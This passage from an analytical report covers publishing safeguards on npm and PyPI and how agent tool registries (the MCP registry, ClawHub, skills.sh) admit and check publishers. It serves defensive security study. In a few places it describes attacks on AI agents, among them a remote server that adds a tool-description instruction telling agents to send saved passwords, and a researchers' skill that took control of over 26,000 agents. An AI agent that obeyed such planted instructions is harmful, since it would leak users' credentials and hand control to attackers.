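An attacker who copies files from a maintainer's laptop then finds no npm token to steal. But anyone who can change the source code, or make the workflow run their own code, may still be able to publish. Someone who takes over the npm account can change the settings.

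Old tokens can also remain in use alongside trusted publishing. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) said that npm would accept releases only from the authorised workflow. But each package could have only one trusted publishing configuration until September 2026, so some maintainers kept a long-lived token, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Attackers used both routes against the Python package ultralytics, compromising the project's GitHub workflows and then its PyPI token, according to PyPI's analysis.

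npm's version also had a flaw of its own. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that npm identified each repository by its name and ignored the permanent number that GitHub gives it. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, someone else could create one with the old name, add a workflow file with the right filename and publish the package. This is the same weakness that lets strangers reuse abandoned names on Hugging Face.

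Researchers at Bloom Security demonstrated the attack on their own package and found more than 1,500 others exposed. Together these had just over a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average, so the flaw mostly affected packages with few users, perhaps partly because GitHub already retired some names that many people had recently used. Nobody knows whether attackers exploited the flaw.

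Bloom reported the problem on 6 June 2026, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A configuration now expires unless it publishes successfully within 48 hours. *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations* (Smith, 2026) calls this change small but important for automated publishing. The first successful release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub did not say whether it had done the same for configurations already in use.

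### How provenance attestations work

npm automatically creates a provenance attestation, the signed record of a release's source and build, when a project uses trusted publishing from a public repository. On PyPI, a project gets one by default if it uses trusted publishing with the standard GitHub workflow step, according to Sigstore, a public signing service. The process has four main steps:

1. The workflow builds the package and calculates its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes.
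2. Sigstore checks the workflow's identity token and issues a certificate that is valid for a few minutes.
3. The workflow signs a statement linking the fingerprint to the repository, the workflow and the exact commit.
4. Sigstore adds the record to a public log, and the registry shows it alongside the release.

An attacker who builds a package on their own computer and publishes it with a stolen token can't produce a genuine attestation for the project's repository. The missing attestation doesn't block the release, though, and helps only if the registry, the installer or the user treats it as a warning.

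OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026) describes interviews with maintainers, security researchers and package users. Less experienced users often lacked the background to interpret the record's technical details, and most cared more about whether a package was useful than whether it was secure. PyPI redesigned its project pages in response. A new security tab and warnings about provenance are meant to help developers check where files came from before installing them (Pogorelec, 2026, *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab*).

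PyPI also has to explain two kinds of attestation. One is evidence about how a file reached PyPI and the other about how it was built, but neither is a review of the code.

### Malicious releases with valid provenance

On 9 September 2026 an attacker published malware with a valid attestation in `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`, an MCP server on npm. The attacker had already gained write access to the project's source code, probably by infecting a developer's computer. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises an investigation by the security company CloudSEK, which named the malware GHAPPIER.

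The attacker changed three lines of the release workflow so that it would run after any change to the main branch, the primary copy of the source. Fourteen minutes later, they rewrote the workflow so that it could publish without anyone's help. Their first malicious version failed and broke installation of the package. The second was the latest version for about 36 minutes. Its single line of malicious code eventually gave the attacker remote control of the user's computer. The code ran when someone started the MCP server, not when they installed the package.

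The attestation was accurate because the project's own workflow had built the package from the project's repository. CloudSEK wrote, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." The company found related code in at least 65 public repositories but no evidence that the attacker had compromised any organisation.

Less than two weeks earlier, an attacker compromised a code-generation tool, `@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen`, without needing a maintainer's account. According to Sharma's *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow* (2026), an outside GitHub user exploited the project's release workflow by proposing changes to the code, which the workflow automatically ran in a job that had permission to request npm publishing credentials. Ten malicious versions appeared within about twenty minutes. Socket's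 *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) confirms that all ten had valid provenance.

Larger projects had already had similar problems. TanStack used two-factor authentication on every maintainer account, trusted publishing and signed attestations, according to Endor Labs. Boost Security's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that the intruder in the Red Hat attack put a fake release workflow on short-lived side branches, where the rules protecting the main branch did not apply. Microsoft found that the attack on AsyncAPI began with a workflow that ran a stranger's code and exposed the access token of the project's automated GitHub account. The attacker used this token to change the source, and the project's genuine release workflows published the result.

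These cases don't show that trusted publishing makes takeovers more likely. Popular projects are attractive targets and may also be quicker to adopt new security tools. If 60% of popular packages used trusted publishing, one would expect about 60% of the takeovers to involve it even if it made no difference.

### The case for keeping attestations

Defenders of provenance can reply that it was never meant to test honesty. Combined with trusted publishing, it prevents an attacker from publishing from their own computer and forces them to go through the project's repository, whose history other people can inspect. GitHub recommends removing long-lived credentials from automated systems as the most useful single step against these attacks.

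The record can also speed up an investigation. Sigstore's log still links the GHAPPIER release to the attacker's commit, so CloudSEK could identify the exact source of the malicious version and recommend an alert for changes to the conditions that start a release workflow. In the code-generation case, the attacker tried to remove the malicious commits from the proposed changes, but GitHub still had copies.

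Users could also set stricter rules about which attestations to accept. A rule that checked the branch as well as the repository, and accepted only releases from the main branch, would have rejected the Red Hat packages but not GHAPPIER, which came from the main branch.

These benefits depend on someone looking for problems. When CloudSEK published its report, 11 days after the GHAPPIER release, neither the maintainer nor the main vulnerability databases had issued a warning. The attacker's servers were still responding five days after the malicious version was withdrawn.

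### Approval and scanning before release

Staged publishing, in which a maintainer approves each release with a second factor, addresses the weakness these attacks exploited. npm made it generally available in May 2026, according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026). The maintainer can restrict the workflow to staging, so that npm rejects direct publishing. With that restriction, GHAPPIER's attacker would also have needed the maintainer's second factor, or a maintainer who approved the release without checking it.

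An approval step is weaker if a stolen credential can satisfy it. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in October 2026 attackers used stolen GitHub tokens both to submit and to approve malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package for connecting to AI models. npm's staged publishing avoids this problem because approval requires a second factor, which a token alone can't supply.

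Staging could also slow a worm even if only some publishers use it. In the earlier example, each infected publisher infected 1.5 others on average. If half the publishers whose credentials the worm steals require approval and reject the malicious releases, the average falls to 0.75 and the outbreak dies out. A worm can spread through obscure packages, so this protection depends on how many publishers use staging, not just on whether the most popular ones do.

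npm also scans new releases before making them available. GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) says that this usually takes about five minutes. npm may then publish the release, hold it for manual review or block it. Publishers of security tools that resemble malware must declare this in the package and use a publishing method that enforces a second factor.

OpenSourceMalware points out that a GitHub engineer had already described scanning every version in April 2026. The important change was that npm could now reject malware before anyone installed it. Even so, the infected keyv 6.0.0 reached users on 4 August, a week after the announcement, and the code-generation tool and GHAPPIER followed. Either the scanner missed these releases or npm had not yet applied it to all of them. Malware that the scanner blocks is never released publicly, so a list of known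 attacks omits most of the scanner's successes.

| How the attacker gets in | Example | Control that could stop it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a leaked password | eslint-scope, 2018 | Second factor | A fake login page can capture the code |
| Steals a stored publishing token | LiteLLM, March 2026 | Trusted publishing without stored tokens | The project may keep an old token |
| Gains the right to change the source | GHAPPIER, September 2026 | Staged approval | A maintainer may approve without checking |
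| Makes a workflow run a stranger's code | Code-generation tool, August 2026 | Safer workflow settings or staged approval | Projects can opt out of both |
| Receives publishing rights from the owner | event-stream, 2018 | None of these | The attacker can approve their own releases |

### The rules in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the strictest npm controls remain optional for most publishers.

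| Control | npm | PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| Second factor | Required for maintainers of high-impact packages | Required for every account |
| Stored tokens | Those that can publish last at most 90 days; those with the bypass option can still publish directly | Allowed, for one project or a whole account |
| Trusted publishing | Optional | Optional |
| Attestations | Automatic with trusted publishing from a public repository | Default with trusted publishing and the standard GitHub workflow step |

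npm also scans releases and applies the 72-hour holds. Every trusted publishing configuration can submit releases for approval, but direct publishing works only if the maintainer turns it on for that configuration. A maintainer can't approve a staged release until the scan is complete, according to GitHub.

Defaults probably matter more than the number of options, since many maintainers never change their settings. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports that many of GitHub's changes between March and July 2026 altered defaults instead of adding options. One change makes Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update service, wait three days before proposing a new version, unless it is a security fix.

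Maintainers' objections have slowed some of the changes. After complaints about the new token rules in autumn 2025, GitHub postponed removing existing authenticator-app logins and further shortening token lifetimes until it had made the alternatives easier to use. The OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* describes the npm team as responsive to such feedback. The foundation, which supports major JavaScript projects, prepared examples of local publishing, a hardened automated system and trusted publishing so maintainers could compare their drawbacks. There seems to be no published count of maintainers who left npm or PyPI because of the rules.

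### Do attackers just change routes?

LiteLLM is the clearest example of a change in how attackers got in. According to PyPI, attackers published malicious versions in March 2026 with a PyPI token that had leaked through Trivy, a compromised security scanner. In October attackers got in through GitHub instead. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) traces this second attack to a LiteLLM master key that nobody had cancelled. This doesn't show that better protection of the PyPI token caused the change, because different attackers may have used whatever credentials they found.

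Attackers may also be adapting to npm 12, which came out in July and blocks installation scripts the user hasn't approved, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). The AsyncAPI malware in July ran when a program imported the package, and GHAPPIER ran when the user started the server, so neither depended on an installation script. But event-stream's malware didn't depend on one in 2018 either, and most of the malicious versions of the code-generation tool still ran during installation, using a build file that npm 12 ignores unless the user approves it.

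When a rule displaces attacks, its effect depends on where the attackers go. Suppose a rule covers 1,000 accounts that each reach 1,000 packages, and leaves out 100,000 accounts that each reach two. Before the rule, attackers take over 10 covered accounts and 20 uncovered accounts a year. Afterwards, they take over 4 covered accounts and 26 uncovered accounts. The total is still 30 takeovers, but the number of packages reached, counted once for each takeover, falls from 10,040 to 4,052. If the six displaced attacks instead hit the covered publishers through their build systems, the number remains 10,040.

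The attacks on TanStack, keyv and Red Hat all reached well-known publishers through build systems. If this is displacement, it is the second kind. But the survey of 2024 and 2025 attributed five of 18 compromises to automated workflows, so attackers were using this route before npm introduced its strictest rules.

### What a fair comparison would need

Comparing the number of recorded attacks before and after a rule would be misleading because that number also depends on the share detected. If attacks fall from 100 to 60 while the share detected rises from 40% to 80%, the recorded number rises from 40 to 48. Slashdot's *Python's CVEs Triple. Anthropic Funds a New Security Developer* (2026) quotes Seth Larson, Python's security developer in residence, as saying that the amount of malware published on and removed from PyPI had risen 60% in a year. A rise in the share detected from 50% to 80%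 would produce the same increase without any additional malware. Most malware on PyPI also arrives in new packages, and rules that protect existing accounts don't stop attackers from opening new accounts.

Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing covered and uncovered packages over the same period:

estimated effect = change in takeover rate for covered packages − change in takeover rate for uncovered packages

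This removes factors that affect both groups equally, such as better scanning across the registry. But if attackers move from covered packages to uncovered ones, the formula counts the shift as an additional benefit. In the example above, it would show a large improvement even though the total number of takeovers hadn't changed.

Attackers also target the two groups at different rates. The blog Adventures in Nodeland describes a campaign against prominent Node.js developers, including the maintainers of Lodash and dotenv, in which someone asked its author to install fake "review software". A fairer comparison would be between packages just above and just below the 2022 threshold of one million weekly downloads. Researchers would have to exclude packages covered for another reason, such as having more than 500 dependents or sharing a maintainer with a high-impact package. Known takeovers are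 so rare that the remaining groups might include only a handful of them.

The effects of the 2026 rules would be even harder to isolate, because npm made at least eight relevant changes between late May and early October. In the same period, copies of the Mini Shai-Hulud malware were circulating, and police in Australia arrested members of TeamPCP, the group behind it. *Shai-Hulud Trinitite Hits @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen* (Benamou, 2026) dates the attack on the code-generation tool to about a day after the arrests, and leaves open whether the attack used leftover access or was someone else's work. Any fall in attacks that autumn could have come from the arrests instead of the new rules.

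Comparing registries has similar problems. PyPI already required everyone to use two-factor authentication, and PyPI (2025) reported that Shai-Hulud had not exploited it. But the worm was designed to spread through npm, so this is weak evidence of which registry had the better rules.

npm and PyPI probably have much of the missing data in their private records. For each month, they could publish the number of releases and confirmed takeovers by publishing method, separating stored tokens, trusted publishing and staged approval. They could also report how many suspicious releases maintainers rejected and how many 72-hour holds ended with the real owner recovering the account.

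## How agent tool registries admit and check publishers

Most agent tool registries require no more than a GitHub login from publishers. They differ more in what they check afterwards. The official MCP registry verifies that a publisher has the right to a name but does not scan code, while ClawHub scans every skill. The skills.sh registry lists skills that their authors never submitted.

### The official MCP registry

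The official registry opened in September 2025, mainly to supply data to other catalogues. Under the plan described in Model Context Protocol (2025), marketplaces would select servers for their own users, and companies with strict security requirements would build private registries from the same data.

A publisher can base its name on an internet domain instead of a GitHub account. The publisher creates a pair of cryptographic keys, places the public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website, and signs in with the private key. The registry tries every valid key it finds in the DNS records, so a publisher who replaces a stolen key must also delete the old record. The registry's authentication guide doesn't set a minimum age for GitHub accounts or domains.

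According to Model Context Protocol, only an owner of a GitHub organisation can now publish servers under its name. Previously, any member could add servers or overwrite existing ones. In an organisation with 500 members, five of them owners, the change reduces the number of accounts an attacker could use from 500 to five.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol registry remove only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, according to its *Moderation Policy*. Its *Terms of Service* also prohibit false claims of affiliation and malware, even for research. The registry leaves code scanning to package registries such as npm and to the marketplaces that reuse its data.

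Anyone who finds a malicious server should report it to the package registry that holds the code and open an issue on GitHub, according to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Maintainers of the Model Context Protocol registry can then mark the server as "deleted". Model Context Protocol recommends that other catalogues keep this status up to date, but their operators decide whether to drop the server. A marketplace that refreshes its data once a day could keep offering a server for almost a day after its deletion.

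### Skill marketplaces

At the time of ClawHavoc, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub. The malicious packages in ClawHavoc came from 12 accounts. The age rule delays an attacker who has to replace a closed account, but not one who opens that many accounts in advance.

ClawHub has since added several checks. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, describe the process as of May 2026:

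1. The publisher uploads a skill or links to its source.
2. Three scanners examine it. VirusTotal looks for known malware, a second scanner looks for risky patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks for instructions that give an agent too much authority.
3. An AI model, almost always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, considers the scan results along with the skill's origin and moderation history. It rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.
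4. ClawHub adds a summary called a skill card and publishes the skill.

A further step, having ClawHub sign each skill, was only a proposal. Pandey and colleagues, who collected their data that summer, found no documented requirement for a review before publication. The two accounts are compatible if the scans mostly inform users instead of blocking skills. Of the 67,453 public skills that Koc and colleagues studied, 25,504 (37.8%) had a "suspicious" rating, so that rating doesn't keep a skill off ClawHub.

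As of March 2026, skills.sh did not require publishers to log in. *Context Matters* explains that the marketplace adds a skill when someone with usage reporting turned on installs it using the skills.sh command-line tool. An author may therefore be listed without knowing it. The marketplace displays results from several outside scanners but downloads the skill itself from GitHub. SkillsDirectory, a similar catalogue, requires a GitHub login and moderates submissions.

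The available data don't clearly show whether stricter checks keep out malicious skills. Pandey and colleagues found signs of malice in 6.6% of their listings from skillsmp, whose documentation describes automated scanning at installation, and in 3.6% of those from ClawHub. But they sampled the two marketplaces differently, and ClawHub's rate was 6.3% before they added more listings to their sample.

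### Curated directories

Large AI companies can select the tools they offer instead of accepting every submission. Microsoft's GitHub runs a directory of MCP servers that users can install with one click in its Copilot assistant or in VS Code. Augment Code's *MCP Registry* reports that GitHub selects servers using signals from their code repositories. NVIDIA is stricter with what it calls verified skills, which it scans, reviews, signs and documents.

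Repository signals may include stars, which are a weak guide to security. *Same Name, Different Server*, a census of MCP servers, found almost no correlation between a server's stars and its number of security findings, though the most popular tenth of servers had the lowest rate of high-severity findings, at 7.5% compared with 11.1% overall.

Before it closed in 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT plugin store required every plugin to pass automated and human checks, according to Li and colleagues. Plugins ran on their developers' own servers and could perform only the operations in a reviewed description. Few developers or users adopted them. Li and colleagues attribute this to the programming skill required and the limits on what plugins could do, not to the review, so the store's failure is weak evidence against reviewing tools.

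The table compares the main registries using the latest information available for each, which dates from March 2026 for skills.sh and SkillsDirectory.

| Registry | Proof of identity | Checks on tools | Where users get the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP registry | GitHub account or control of a domain | Name and package ownership, but no code scan | npm, PyPI and similar registries, or a remote server |
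| ClawHub | GitHub account, more than a week old in early 2026 | Three scanners and an AI verdict | ClawHub |
| skills.sh | None | Results from outside scanners | GitHub |
| SkillsDirectory | GitHub account | Moderation and more than 50 scanning rules | GitHub or its own website |
| Smithery, a platform for remote MCP servers | Unclear | A "verified" badge for some servers | Runs behind Smithery's own domain |
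| GitHub's MCP registry | Unclear | Selection by repository signals | Unclear |

### Changes after publication

An MCP server may change a great deal after a user chooses it. The census covered all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 that had more than one.

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in description, packages or remote address | 4,547 | 51.1% |
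| At least one "silent" change | About 3,610 | 40.6% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% |

A change counts as silent if a server's description or destination changes while its identifiers stay the same. Most of these changes are probably less alarming than the term suggests, because any rewritten description counts. Of the servers with a silent change, about 90% (3,242 servers) had a rewritten description. Anyone who compares the registry's records can see these edits, but the protocol doesn't notify people who have already installed the server.

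Many of the changes may also be early corrections. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. A typo fixed an hour after publishing counts the same as a description rewritten to mislead people.

A move to another host matters more, because the user's software then sends requests, and perhaps passwords, to a different machine under the same name. The census treats most of the 370 moves as routine, such as a developer changing hosting companies. But neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

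The registry cannot detect changes to the tools themselves. An agent gets its list of tools by connecting to the server, which sends each tool's name, description and required inputs. The registry's records have no field for this information, and none of the 72,606 version records contained it. If the operator of a weather server adds an instruction to a tool's description for agents to send their saved passwords with each request, an agent will read it the next time it connects, but the registry's record will not change.

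The census also scanned the public source code of 14,353 servers for security problems and found no tool descriptions with obvious malicious instructions. This is reassuring about crude attacks, but the scanner would miss disguised instructions, and operators of remote servers may run different code from what they publish.

In a manual check of 294 of the scanner's findings, only 56% were correct. The sample contained 42 findings from each of seven classes of problem, although some classes are much more common than others. Precision, the share of findings that were correct, ranged from 17% for possible command injection, where a server might run an attacker's commands, to 93% for dependencies with no fixed version. Weighting each class by the number of servers flagged gives a precision of about 68%. Correcting for false alarms lowered the census's estimate of the share of servers with a high-severity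 problem from 11.1% to about 7.6%.

These errors affect the finding that servers with silent changes had almost three times the odds of a high-severity problem, but not the figures for changes between versions, which come from the registry's own records. The comparison also doesn't adjust for project size. Larger projects may change more often, and they have more code in which the scanner could find a problem.

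The census has no results by publisher, so the 370 servers that moved might belong to 370 publishers or to a few companies that each moved many servers at once. The registry's data could help show which, because each server's name begins with the publisher's GitHub name or domain.

### When scanners disagree

Only 468 of the 67,453 skills in the ClawHub dataset (0.69%) got a warning from all three scanners. Much of the disagreement arises because some scanners raise warnings more often than others, so the low overlap doesn't by itself show that the scanners are unreliable.

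| Scanner | Skills flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 7.7% |
| Code and text patterns | 4,434 | 6.6% |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 48.7% |

All three scanners could have flagged the same skill in at most 6.6% of cases. They all flagged 468 of the same skills, compared with about 170 expected by chance if their warnings were unrelated, so their warnings were modestly related. SkillSpector accounted for 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged.

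The scanners also look for different things. A note-taking skill may need access to private meeting records. That access warrants a warning from SkillSpector but doesn't make the skill malware. Koc and colleagues, some of whom work for NVIDIA or the foundation behind OpenClaw, conclude that a registry should not rely on one scanner to accept or reject skills.

The AI model that gives ClawHub's final verdict receives the scanners' results as input, so its verdict is not a reliable test of the scanners. The model rated 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of these and SkillSpector only 14, while no scanner had flagged 50 of them. Koc and colleagues did not release human judgements that would show how many of the 206 verdicts were right.

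Skills from trusted publishers can also receive warnings. A known OpenClaw maintainer published a skill for controlling Roku televisions, and ClawHub rated it suspicious because it included poorly explained ways to send commands remotely. The skill had a genuine purpose, as the maintainer's reputation suggested, but that reputation was not good evidence that the skill was safe.

*Context Matters* tried to reduce false alarms by examining the GitHub project around each flagged skill. Of 2,887 pairs of a flagged skill and its repository, only 15 (0.5%) still looked suspicious. The check was limited because it read at most 100 lines from each of up to three code files. It also treated a skill as more legitimate if its project was established, which would help an attacker who had taken over the project's account.

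### What skills declare

A skill's author can list tools that the agent may use without asking the user each time. This list could help reviewers see what a skill is meant to do, but Pandey and colleagues found one in only 770 of 6,061 skills with a readable header (12.7%).

Of those 770 skills, 457 (59%) left out at least one kind of access that their files seemed to involve, most often running commands or using the network. Another 304 (39%) listed access they didn't seem to need, though some skills are in both groups. Only 166 listed exactly the access they seemed to need. These figures depend on an AI model's reading of each skill. They exclude access to passwords and other credentials, which the format has no way to list.

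An author's list of a skill's tools doesn't restrict what the skill can use. If a tool is missing from the list, the agent may still ask for permission to use it. Listing too many tools can do more harm than leaving tools out, because it removes those requests. With either error, a marketplace that relied on authors' lists would often misjudge what a skill can do.

On ClawHub, 88% of the skills with a tool list understated their access, compared with 31% on skillsmp. A few publishers could account for some of this difference. If all 266 of the largest publisher's skills had a tool list copied from one template, the rate for everyone else could be anywhere from about 38% to 90%. Pandey and colleagues don't report how many of that publisher's skills had a list.

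### Concentration of hosts

Different publishers may depend on the same company to keep their servers online. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to connect to 179 remote servers and reached 76. Of these, 65 had addresses on the network of Cloudflare, a company that delivers web traffic. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of concentration, was 0.736 across networks, far above the 0.25 that Sohail uses as the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

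Much of this result comes from the sample. Sohail tried 150 servers from Smithery and reached 56, but tried only 29 from the official registry and reached 20. All 56 Smithery servers used Smithery's own domain, and none of the other 20 did. Sohail doesn't break down the network figures by registry, but if all 56 Smithery servers were on Cloudflare, the results would be as follows.

| Servers included | Cloudflare's share | HHI |
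|---|---|---|
| All 76, as sampled | 86% | 0.74 |
| Both registries, with equal weight | 73% | 0.54 |
| The 20 from the official registry | 45% | 0.28 |

Even the last figure is slightly above the threshold, but 20 servers are too few for a firm conclusion and may not be typical of the official registry. Sohail describes the 29 candidates as every remote server listed there, but there were far more by August 2026, since the census found 370 servers that had changed their remote host. Sohail also dates the measurements to June 2025, three months before the official registry opened, so it is unclear what stage of the registry's growth they represent.

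The HHI measures concentration among the networks that carry traffic to the servers, not among the publishers who control the servers. A Cloudflare outage could make many servers unreachable at once. But Cloudflare often passes traffic to machines that another company runs, so an attacker who wanted to change the servers' code might have to break in somewhere else. The HHI also counts each server equally, whether it has ten users or a million.

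Smithery's shared gateway requires users to log in before they can connect. Login requirements blocked Sohail's scanner from 53 of the 56 Smithery servers and ten of the other 20. A login protects a server from strangers, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking the server's tools for malicious instructions. The scanner could examine only seven of the 76 servers, and it found all seven safe. Smithery may be able to scan the servers behind its own gateway, so a shared host could either help or hinder security checks.

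### When the registry is the weak point

A flaw in a registry's checks can put careful publishers at risk. In May 2026, security databases published two such flaws in the MCP registry's software.

The first flaw involved containers, which package a program together with everything it needs to run. A publisher who lists a container in the MCP registry must show that they own it, which the registry checks by reading a label on the container. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-45781 Detail*, the registry skipped this check if the service storing the container was too busy to answer. Any logged-in publisher could then have listed someone else's container under their own name. The listing would have been misleading but would not have given them control over the container's code, which may help explain the low severity score of 3.5 out of 10 in OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026).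 Version 1.7.9 of the registry software fixed the flaw.

The second flaw could have let an attacker publish under another person's name. It involved the signed identity tokens that GitHub gives to automated workflows. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026) explains that separate copies of the registry software accepted the same tokens. Someone who ran a malicious registry could therefore have collected a publisher's token and used it to publish on another registry. The attack worked only if the publisher first used the malicious registry, and OSV's *GHSA-95c3-6vvw-4mrq* (2026) gives it a severity of 2.1. A strong password and a security key would not have given the publisher any extra protection.

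Both skills.sh and SkillsDirectory had a weakness because they linked to GitHub instead of keeping their own copies of skills. As on Hugging Face, if an author renames their account, a stranger may be able to claim the old name. *Context Matters* found seven repositories open to this attack, containing 121 skills in total. The researchers registered the old account names themselves to keep attackers out.

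Most of these skills had few users. The median for those on skills.sh was 25 downloads, though one had 2,032. The researchers tested only repositories with at least five stars, so the true number of exposed skills was probably higher.

ClawHub avoids this risk by distributing its own copies, but its public API revealed the email address linked to each publisher's GitHub account, which neither the ClawHub website nor a GitHub profile displays by default. An attacker could have used those addresses to phish the publishers of the most popular skills.

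## Whether agent tool registries should be governed by publisher

A registry can check each tool or the accounts that publish tools, and checking accounts looks easier when a few of them account for much of the risk. In 2018, twenty npm maintainers could together have affected more than half of the registry's packages. On ClawHub, a single account uploaded 677 of the 1,184 malicious packages that Antiy CERT found. Giving twenty people security keys, or closing one account, takes far less work than reviewing every package.

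These two examples support different policies. Security keys protect influential honest publishers from account theft. This policy works if a few publishers have most of the reach, attackers target their accounts, and the keys stop them. Closing accounts is meant to exclude malicious publishers, which works only if a few actors do most of the harm and can't easily return under new names. A registry might have good evidence for one policy and none for the other.

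### Protecting influential publishers

Honest publishers want to keep their accounts because their users know them by name. A registry can therefore set stricter rules for popular publishers, such as requiring a security key, with little risk that they will open new accounts to avoid the rules. An attacker who fakes enough downloads to qualify as popular does little harm, because the attacker then has to buy a security key too. Fake downloads would do much more harm if the registry exempted popular publishers from scanning.

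Influential publishers are harder to identify in skill marketplaces than in npm. Researchers can rank npm maintainers using the dependency graph, but skill marketplaces rely mainly on download counts and ratings, and the ClawHavoc attackers inflated both. Li and colleagues suggest giving more weight to verified results of installations than to raw downloads.

A well-protected publisher can also accept a bad contribution in good faith. In the Air Security test described earlier, the researchers proposed their skill to an open-source community repository. The maintainers reviewed and accepted it, so stronger logins for them would not have kept it out. According to Li and colleagues, the researchers then advertised the skill on Instagram to designers and marketers and gained control of more than 26,000 agents.

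### Why malicious publishers can come back

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) studies networks in which strangers' computers share work. Such a network may store a file on several computers in case one is hostile, but this fails if a single attacker poses as all of them. Douceur named this a Sybil attack and proved that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, it is always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

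Three of Douceur's results apply to common ways of screening new accounts:

- Suppose every newcomer must pass a test of resources, such as solving a computational puzzle. An attacker with 100 times the resources of the weakest honest user can pass as 100 users.
- If newcomers don't all take the test at the same time, even a weak attacker can create any number of identities by taking it again and again.
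- If newcomers need q existing members to vouch for them, q dishonest members can admit any number of fake ones.

A marketplace that asked three established publishers to vouch for each new one would therefore be open to anyone who controlled three established accounts.

A registry is a central authority, so Douceur's proof doesn't rule out excluding bad publishers. But the registry has to check that each person has only one account. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that in practice somebody must do this by hand or in person, which is expensive, and must also cancel lost and stolen identities. Most agent tool registries rely on GitHub accounts instead. Douceur warned that systems that use another organisation's identity checks can become less secure when that organisation changes its rules. If GitHub made it easier to open accounts in bulk, the registries' protection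 would weaken even if their own rules stayed the same.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines how people behave when they can drop a bad reputation by changing their name. In its model, strangers meet in pairs and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get 1 point each. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them.

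With permanent names, the players can punish a cheat in the next round. Cheating gains 1 point now (2 instead of 1) and costs 2 points later (−1 instead of 1), unless the cheat has already left. It therefore doesn't pay if

2 × (1 − α) ≥ 1, which means α ≤ 1/2.

When players can change names freely, a cheater can return as a newcomer and escape punishment. Established players can restore the penalty by treating every newcomer badly for a while, so that starting over under a new name is as bad as keeping a bad reputation. Honest newcomers then suffer for other people's cheating. Friedman and Resnick proved that when players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than this one.

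A marketplace might similarly make new publishers wait, limit their uploads or rank their tools lower. These "dues" deter an attacker only if they cost more than one attack earns, and a skill that steals a cryptocurrency wallet might earn a lot. They must also add to the attacker's costs for each account, which ClawHub's one-week age rule did not do.

### A cap of five skills

If a marketplace let each new account publish at most five skills, the publisher smp_170 would need 17 accounts to publish its 85 malicious skills, and the ClawHub account with 677 would need 136. The table shows what the accounts would cost at two made-up prices, $1 for an account that needs only an email address and $50 for one that needs a convincing identity document.

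| Operation | Malicious items | Accounts needed | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smp_170 | 85 | 17 | $17 | $850 |
| hightower6eu | 677 | 136 | $136 | $6,800 |
| All of Antiy CERT's list, if one actor was responsible | 1,184 | 237 | $237 | $11,850 |

The cap adds 20 cents to the cost of each malicious skill at the lower price and $10 at the higher one. On ClawHub, the 60 packages from moonshine-100rze had an average of 238 downloads each, so $10 per package would be about four cents per download. The cap wouldn't affect some attackers at all, because they already publish about one package per account. The CuteBoi campaign on npm used more than 1,000 accounts for about 1,200 packages.

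A cap could even make enforcement harder. When a registry confirms that one skill is malicious, it can suspend the account and check everything else the account has published. Suppose each of smp_170's 85 skills independently has a 2% chance of discovery. If they all belong to one account, there is an 82% chance that the registry finds at least one, so it removes about 70 on average. If the attacker spreads them over 17 accounts, five to each, each account has only a 10% chance of discovery, and the registry removes about eight on average. A registry with a cap therefore needs a way to link accounts run by the same publisher. Suspending an account is better than deleting it, because its owner may be the victim of a takeover.

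The cap would burden honest publishers much more than attackers. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), another version of the study that identified smp_170, lists 98,380 skills from 11,246 code repositories, an average of 8.7 each. If every repository belonged to a different new account, the cap would allow at most 56,230 of these skills and block at least 42,150, or 43%. It would block more if some publishers owned several repositories. Only 80 of the blocked skills would be smp_170's, so for each of those the cap would block more than 500 others that the researchers hadn't confirmed as malicious.

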